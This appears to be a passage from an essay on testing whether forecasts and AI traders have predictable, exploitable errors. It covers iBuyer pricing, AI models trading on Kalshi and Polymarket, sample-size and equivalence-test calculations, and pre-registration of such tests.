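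Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2020), in *Why is Intermediating Houses so Difficult?*, looked for signs of adverse selection in American home sales from 2013 to 2018. A home's recorded features, postcode and sale date explained over 80% of the variation in prices when an iBuyer was involved, compared with 68% in other sales. Prices in those other sales apparently reflected things that the algorithms missed but an owner would know about, such as a view or a neighbour's neglected house. The iBuyers seem to have understood the danger, as they bought nothing from the quarter of homes hardest to price from recorded features, even in areas where they were active. Among the homes they did buy, they earned the least on those that were harder to price, as one would expect if owners were accepting the offers that were too high.

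Overall, though, owners did not beat the algorithms. The iBuyers paid about 3.6% less than other buyers paid for similar homes, or roughly $9,000 on an average house, and resold them for about 1.6% more than other sellers got. They earned about 5% per home before costs such as labour, financing and taxes. If they had mostly bought homes with hidden faults, the resale prices should have been low. Many owners probably knew the offer was low and accepted it because they needed to move quickly, so an acceptance is not reliable evidence that the owner thought the estimate was too high.

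In the third quarter of 2021, Zillow bought 9,680 homes and sold only 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021). It wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million, or about $31,000 for every home it bought that quarter, because it expected to sell them for less than it had paid (Zillow Group, 2021). It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, and it closed the programme.

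Stanford GSB reports that Amit Seru, one of Buchak's co-authors, was not surprised, because their paper had already described how hard it is to value homes both quickly and accurately. But the loss alone doesn't show that sellers knew their homes' value better than Zillow did. Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed the unpredictability of home prices. If Zillow misjudged where the whole market was heading, it would have overvalued the homes of owners who refused its offers as well as those who accepted. Its thousands of purchases would then be closer to one bad forecast than to thousands of separate errors.

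An iBuyer could distinguish these explanations using its own records. Many of the homes whose owners refused its offers later sell to someone else, and it could compare those sale prices with its valuations. If its valuations were too high by the same amount for accepted and refused offers, the sellers' choices contained no information about its errors. If they were too high by much more for accepted offers, the owners could spot errors in the algorithm's valuations. Buchak and colleagues used data on sales and listings, which don't include refused offers.

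### AI traders in prediction markets

The most striking claims about AI and betting come from company founders. One told Scott Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, an American prediction market. Another said his AI was beating the stock market by 25%. Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that he believed them, but neither claim came with audited accounts.

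If the Kalshi story is accurate, luck is a poor explanation. The money grew about 57,000-fold, and at fair prices the chance of that is at most one in 57,000. We are unlikely to hear about traders who failed, but it would take tens of thousands of them to make one such success likely. There is no proof that one account did this without further deposits, and no record of how it was done. The AI may have forecast better than the market, reacted to news sooner, or spotted contracts whose terms other traders had misread.

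Published records from 2026 are much less impressive. In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six AI models $10,000 each in real money to trade on Kalshi. The models decided what to trade every 15 to 45 minutes for 57 days, and the researchers checked every account against the exchange's records after each round. Each model lost between 16.0% and 30.8% of its money. On Polymarket, the same models lost only 1.1% on average over four weeks. There they could choose from all contracts instead of a fixed list, but they also traded much less, and one never traded.

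A partial trading record can be misleading. A version of xAI's Grok 4.20 was up 15.5% at its peak on 6 February but finished down 20%. Someone who stopped the test at the peak could have reported that the model was a profitable trader. But by Ville's inequality, a trader with no edge has up to an 87% chance of being up 15.5% at some point. On Polymarket, the same model won 71.4% of its settled bets and still lost 1.85%, which is possible because a win rate doesn't measure how much each win pays.

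Four newer models traded for three days with simulated money, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 6.02% on Polymarket. This result deserves almost no weight because three days is too short and simulated orders always go through, whereas the exchange often rejected real orders because nobody wanted the other side.

The six losing models are now well behind the best available, and some of their losses came from trading costs. The gap between the buying and selling price was often 2 to 5 cents per contract, so a model that bought at 50 cents might get only 48 if it sold. *PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026) replayed old Kalshi trading data and likewise found that agents that traded naively could do badly because of fees and losing contracts.

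Even large, verified trading profits would not show that an AI is epistemically efficient relative to people. An AI that profits from human traders can predict errors in market prices, but testing efficiency requires people to try to predict errors in the AI's own estimates. People might succeed even against a profitable AI, since each side may know things the other doesn't. An AI can also profit by trading only in markets it understands well. If it had to post prices in every market, people could bet against its weakest estimates.

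Market prices also have known flaws that an AI could exploit without being a very good forecaster. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes a study of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four platforms. The forecasts were well calibrated overall but systematically too high or too low in some very important areas. A trader might make money just by correcting for those biases.

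### Why a lack of profit is weak evidence

A system's errors may be predictable even if nobody makes money betting against it, because trading costs can make small errors unprofitable to exploit. If the system forecasts 70% but sells at 73% and buys at 67%, an expert who knows that the true chance is 72% can't profit. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020) explains that unfavorable odds for the bettor make the test conservative, so a twentyfold gain after fees is still good evidence that the errors are predictable. But a tester who also wants to learn from bettors' failure to profit should remove trading costs, which is easy with play money.

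Limits on stakes slow the gains of even a very well-informed bettor. Zhang and colleagues let each model put at most 15% of its account into any one market, and they recognised that this would hold back a model that correctly judged a 60-cent contract to have a 90% chance of paying out. Under Kelly's rule, the model would stake 75% of its account on that bet. With the 15% limit, its wealth grows less than a third as fast as it would under Kelly's rule.

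In a thin market, a bettor may find nobody to take the other side, or may move the price by betting. Alexander notes that a human trader can spend hours finding a mispriced contract and then bet only a few thousand dollars before the price corrects. Many experts will reasonably decide that this isn't worth their time. If few people bet, the one specialist who could have spotted the errors may not be among them.

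Some experts know a lot but bet badly, like the ones who would have lost everything by saying 100%. Testers can avoid the problem of poor betting by asking experts only for probabilities and letting an analyst choose the stakes. If the experts choose their own stakes, paying them according to the logarithm of their final wealth gives them a reason to follow Kelly's rule, whereas paying them in proportion to that wealth encourages them to stake everything.

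Finance has a more fundamental version of this difficulty, the joint-hypothesis problem. Economists can't test whether share prices are efficient without also assuming how much return investors demand for taking risks. If some shares earn unusually high returns, the market may have priced them wrongly, or investors may be getting a fair reward for a risk the economists left out. The iBuyers' 5% is similarly ambiguous, because it partly reflects what owners will pay for a quick sale.

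Part of this problem goes away when the system posts its own probabilities as prices, because each price is meant to be the probability itself, with no reward for risk or waiting. But bettors may still fail to profit because they have limited stakes or time. Testers can check for this by altering some of the prices, as with the altered forecasts described earlier, and keeping bets on those prices in a separate account.

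## Working out how many cases the test needs

Any of these tests can miss exploitable error if it uses too few cases. Before running a test, testers need to work out the smallest error it could detect, and afterwards they need to report how large an error they ruled out.

### Why a non-significant result is not evidence of efficiency

A result is significant at the 5% level if chance alone would produce a result at least as extreme less than 5% of the time. The power of a test is its probability of giving a significant result when a real effect of a given size exists. Researchers usually aim for 80% power.

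As Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) explain in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, a non-significant result can arise because there is no meaningful difference or because the sample was too small or too variable to reveal one. For example, *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) tested on 202 questions whether deliberation improves language models' forecasts. Log loss fell by 0.020 (p = 0.017) when the models shared the same information and by 0.022 (p = 0.182) when each had different information. The second improvement was slightly larger but not significant, because it varied about twice as much from question to question. In that condition, the test had 80% power only for improvements of 0.047 or more.

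Claims that AI has caught up with the best human forecasters are often based on non-significant results. When the Forecasting Research Institute reported likely parity on ForecastBench, it did not say how small a gap would count as parity. Wilson reported a near-tie from Metaculus with a p-value of 0.935, but that result is compatible with a true lead of about five points for either side.

### Three calculations

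For 80% power at the 5% level, the number of independent cases needed is roughly

n = (2.8 × spread / effect)²,

where the spread is the standard deviation from case to case. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, which limits false positives to 5%, and 0.84, which gives the 80% power. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives a version of this formula for comparing language models.

Suppose an expert says whether each of a system's median estimates is too high or too low. If the system is efficient, the expert will be right half the time, with a spread of 0.5. Detecting an expert who is right 55% of the time takes (2.8 × 0.5 / 0.05)², or about 780 cases. Detecting one who is right 60% of the time takes about 195. With only 100 cases, the test would detect an expert who is right 55% of the time about one time in six.

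For Brier scores, testers can estimate the spread from earlier results. *The Copier Line* compared superforecasters with the market on 57 ForecastBench questions. The superforecasters' Brier score was 0.0173 lower (better), with a 95% interval for the difference of −0.0354 to −0.0016. A 95% interval is 3.92 standard errors wide, so the standard error is 0.0338 / 3.92 = 0.0086. Multiplying by √57 gives a spread of about 0.065 per question. Detecting an edge of 0.01 therefore takes about 330 questions, and detecting an edge of 0.005 takes about 1,300.

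By the same formula, a test with 57 questions has 80% power only if the true edge is 0.024 or more. If the superforecasters' true edge is 0.0173, a repeat with 57 questions would give a significant result only about half the time.

The spread will differ for other forecasters, but testers can put a rough upper limit on it before any question resolves. MacKay's *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) shows that chance contributes no more to the spread than the typical (root-mean-square) gap between the two sets of forecasts. If experts typically differ from the system by ten percentage points, detecting an edge of 0.01 should take at most about 780 questions. MacKay also calculates that, on questions with a true probability of 50%, a forecaster who is always ten points off has a 16% chance over 100 questions, and a 2% chance over 400, of beating someone who knows the true probabilities.

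Showing that experts can predict the residuals takes fewer cases than showing that their corrections lower the Brier score. In the running example, where the right correction to each forecast is ten points, the signed residual averages 0.1 with a spread of 0.45, so 160 questions are enough. The Brier score improves by 0.01 with a spread of 0.09, which takes about 630 questions to detect. The difference follows from the earlier formula for the benefit of an edit, 2dr − d². When the edit *d* is the right size, subtracting d² halves the average gain but leaves the spread unchanged, and detecting half the effect takes four times as many cases. Testers looking for exploitable error should therefore test the signed residual or the regression slope, and compare Brier scores when deciding whether to adopt a particular correction.

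In the betting test, suppose Rosa can buy contracts at 50 cents on events that really have a 53% chance. Kelly's rule tells her to stake 6% of her money each time, so her wealth grows at an average logarithmic rate of

0.53 × ln 1.06 + 0.47 × ln 0.94 ≈ 0.0018

per bet. Multiplying her money by 20 requires total growth of ln 20, or about 3.0, so she should expect to need roughly 1,650 bets. For an 80% chance of getting there, she needs about 2,400. A one-sided test with a fixed number of bets would need about 1,700 for the same power, so being free to check the results and stop at any time costs her about 40% more bets.

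These figures assume that Rosa knows the size of her edge. MacKay warns that growth falls quickly when a bettor stakes too much. If Rosa thought the true chance was 56%, she would stake 12% each time, and her expected growth would be almost zero. Her chance of reaching $20 within 2,400 bets would fall from 80% to about 60%, even though she was right about the direction of every error.

### Putting an upper bound on exploitable error

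To support a claim of efficiency, testers need to show that any exploitable error is too small to matter. They first choose a margin, which is the largest predictable error they are willing to ignore. Then they run two one-sided tests to check whether the mean signed residual could be as high as the margin or as low as minus the margin. If they reject both possibilities at the 5% level, they conclude that the mean lies within the margin. This is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval for the mean lies within the margin.

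Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, lists four possible outcomes when researchers test both for a difference and for equivalence. They might look like this with a margin of 0.05 and forecasts of about 70%:

| Forecasts judged | Mean signed residual | 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 0.01 | −0.02 to 0.04 | Any predictable error is within the margin |
| 500 | 0.10 | 0.06 to 0.14 | The experts can predict errors large enough to matter |
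| 8,000 | 0.02 | 0.01 to 0.03 | The experts can predict errors, but only within the margin |
| 160 | 0.03 | −0.04 to 0.10 | Inconclusive |

A conventional significance test would return "no significant difference" for both the first and last rows. It would also classify the third row as a failure of efficiency, which strictly speaking it is, though the organisation may decide not to act on it.

Testers should also check the "too low" and "too high" calls separately against the margin. If every forecast is ten points too low and an expert randomly makes equal numbers of each call, the signed residuals across both calls together will average zero.

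The margin should come from the decision that depends on the result. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), which compared safety scores for AI models run in different ways, used two percentage points as the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a decision to deploy. For forecasts, the cost of the experts can set the margin. Suppose an expert review costs a hospital $10 per forecast, and the hospital estimates that lowering the forecast's Brier score by 0.01 is worth $40. The review pays for itself only if it lowers the score by more than 0.0025, which is 0.05 squared, so the margin is five percentage points.

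If the true mean is zero, the number of cases needed for 80% power is about

n = 8.6 × spread² / margin².

For forecasts of 70%, the test needs about 720 cases for a margin of five percentage points, 4,500 for two points and 18,000 for one point. If the experts really can predict an error of 2.5 points, the test needs about 2,100 cases to show that the predictable error is below five points.

The 8.6 comes from Lakens. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) uses 6.2, which gives each of the two tests 80% power. But both tests must succeed to show equivalence, and the chance of that is only 60%. In one of Singh's examples, 2,730 questions are supposed to be enough to show that two compressed versions of a model are within two points of each other, but the correct figure is nearly 3,800. The smaller multiplier is right when only one direction matters, such as when a hospital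 wants to know whether its experts' edits improve the Brier score by more than some amount.

Researchers seldom set a margin in advance. Singh audited 16 published claims that a compressed language model performs as well as the original and found no preset margin in any of them. Testers without a margin can still report the smallest one their data would satisfy, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) cautions that such a bound rules out larger effects but doesn't establish equivalence, since nobody decided beforehand that smaller effects were unimportant. One of its comparisons, with only 33 items, had a bound of 0.43 standard deviations, which the paper treats as too wide to support a conclusion.

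Estimates of combination value need a further correction, because even useless judgments seem to help a little when the analyst fits their weight to the same cases used to measure the improvement. With one fitted weight, the illusory improvement in the Brier score averages about 0.21/*n* for forecasts of 70%, or 0.004 with 50 questions. That is slightly more than the improvement Tiwari and colleagues found on Manifold. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) corrected for a similar bias in log loss and found that language models on ForecastBench improved on the market price by about 0.001 per question, compared with about 0.09 for superforecasters. The superforecasters' figure comes from a single round with 56 questions.

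### Questions that resolve together

These calculations assume that the cases are independent. ForecastBench takes up to eight forecasts on each of its statistical questions, according to *The Copier Line*, and someone who is wrong about one of them is probably wrong about others. If each group has *k* linked cases and any two of them have a correlation of ρ, testers should divide the number of cases by the design effect:

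design effect = 1 + (k − 1)ρ.

For eight questions with a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 4.5, so the eight are equivalent to 8/4.5, or about 1.8, independent questions. A thousand forecasts on questions grouped this way are equivalent to about 220 independent ones. The test that needed 720 independent cases would need about 3,240 correlated ones.

Adding questions about the same event soon stops helping. If their correlation is 0.5, even a thousand questions about one election count as fewer than two independent ones, so testers should look for more events.

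The relevant correlation is between the signed residuals, so it depends partly on whether the expert objects to linked forecasts for the same reason. Testers can estimate it from a pilot, or let the standard error account for it:

standard error = √[Σ (sum of deviations from the mean within each group)²] / n.

Miller used a formula of this kind on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The standard error was three times as large as it would have been for independent questions, so the test is only as precise as one with about 1,000 independent questions. On another reading test, RACE-H, the standard error was only 10% larger. The formula understates the uncertainty when there are few groups, so it isn't reliable for a test based on three or four elections.

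Some of the noise may come from the system giving different answers to the same question. In one of Miller's examples, which has 198 questions, averaging ten answers per question reduces the smallest detectable difference between two models from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. But averaging changes the system being tested, so it is appropriate only if the organisation also plans to average several runs when it uses the system.

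### Rare large errors and small constant ones

The earlier system's forecasts were 30 points too low on a recognisable 1% of cases, which raised its Brier score by 0.0009. Forecasts that are three points too low on every case raise the score by the same amount, but the two flaws take very different numbers of cases to detect. The figures below assume that events happen about 70% of the time.

| How the testers look for the error | Constant 3-point error | 30-point error on 1% of cases |
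|---|---|---|
| Average the residuals over a random sample | 1,800 cases | 180,000 cases |
| Take a random sample but analyse the 1% separately | – | 1,800 cases, about 18 of them in the group |
| Collect cases only from the 1% | – | About 20 cases |

The rare error changes the overall average by only 0.3 points. A system could therefore pass an equivalence test with a one-point margin while being badly wrong about every patient with a certain rare disease. If those patients matter, the testers need to set a separate margin for them and collect enough of their cases.

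If nobody has noticed the group, testers can't collect its cases deliberately, and a random sample may miss it. A weakness that affects 1% of cases has about a 5% chance of not appearing in a random sample of 300. Finding no sign of a weakness in 300 cases therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, only weaknesses that affect more than 1% of cases and that testers would recognise.

### Testing many experts or systems at once

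In the earlier example of fifty experts, luck alone made two or three seem able to predict the system's errors. *The Copier Line* had a larger version of this problem when it compared 527 ForecastBench entries with the market price in August 2026. Even if every entry had been exactly as accurate as the market, about 13 would have seemed significantly better by chance.

The analysis used the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which aims to keep false discoveries to 5% of all discoveries. The method sorts the *p*-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no greater than its rank × 0.05/527. That result and all those before it count as discoveries. By this standard, 442 entries scored worse than the market price they had been shown, and none scored better.

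The comparison was slightly harder than that description suggests, because the scoring compared entries with the market price on the day the forecasts were due, ten days after the price that the forecasters saw. The newer price was more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.0767 against 0.0843 for the older price, so fewer entries would probably have lost to the older one.

The method also limited the test's ability to find winners. The analysis estimated each *p*-value by redrawing the entry's questions at random 2,000 times, so no *p*-value could be below 0.0005. A single winner would have needed one below 0.0001, so at least six entries had to beat the market for any of them to count, however good they were. This did not affect the result, since the smallest *p*-value was 0.004, but anyone who tests 500 experts this way needs to redraw the questions well over 10,000 times.

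The two best results were for Cassi AI's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017). *The Copier Line* argues that these two need no correction because other people had already named them in public. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's human reference point, but less convincing for Cassi's system, which the Forecasting Research Institute singled out because it topped the same leaderboard. A fair uncorrected test of Cassi's system would use only questions that resolved after the institute's post.

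The simplest correction for many tests divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With this correction, each of 500 hypotheses needs only about 2.9 times as many cases as a single hypothesis tested alone. Making one pooled test of all the experts the main result, then retesting any promising individuals on new questions, usually takes fewer cases.

Ranking individuals by how much they add is harder still. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* split the questions in each ForecastBench round into random halves and ranked the language models separately on each half. Rankings by Brier score correlated at 0.87 between halves, but rankings by the slope of the encompassing regression correlated at only 0.22. Part of the reason may be that the models hardly differed in what they added. Either way, an organisation should not pick its best experts from a single round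 of estimated slopes.

### Peeking and choosing subgroups

An analyst who tests the results at the 5% level after each fifth of the data, and stops at the first significant result, has a 14% chance of a false positive. With ten looks, the chance is 19%. To keep the chance at or below 5%, the analyst can test only at the end, use a stricter threshold (about 1.6% at each of five looks), or use the betting test, which allows any number of looks.

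Public leaderboards encourage peeking. ForecastBench updates its leaderboard every night, and Cassi's system first passed the superforecasters on market questions on 29 June 2026. If two forecasters are equally good, the one behind will often take the lead at some point, so taking the lead for the first time is poor evidence that it is better. Testers who peek can also wrongly conclude that a system is efficient if they stop as soon as the confidence interval fits inside the margin.

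Testing many subgroups also produces false positives, as in the earlier example of ten Polymarket price ranges. A subtler mistake is to conclude that experts can predict errors on elections but not on the economy because only the election result is significant. In the deliberation study, the two improvements were almost the same size, but only one was significant. The analyst needs to test the difference between the topics directly. If each topic supplies half the cases, detecting a difference of a given size takes four times as many cases as detecting an overall effect of that size.

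### What to register in advance

Testers can protect themselves from these temptations by publishing a dated plan before any question resolves. It should state:

- The system's version, the comparator, the domain, and how the testers will choose the questions.
- The one statistic that will decide the main result, such as the mean signed residual, and how the scoring will treat abstentions and skipped questions.
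- The margin, with the reason for it.
- The planned number of cases and of separate events, with the spread and correlation that the testers assumed. If an outside tournament fixes the number of questions, the plan should give the smallest effect that the test could detect.
- Which questions count as linked.
- When the test will end, and how many times anyone will analyse the results before then.
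- Which experts and subgroups the testers will examine separately, and how they will correct for the number of tests. They can still explore other groups, but should confirm anything they find on new questions.
- The grounds for dropping a question, such as an ambiguous outcome, and who will decide without seeing the forecasts.
- What the organisation will do after each of the four possible outcomes, including an inconclusive one. Singh's plan included a promise worth copying: "we will not interpret failure to reject a difference as equivalence".
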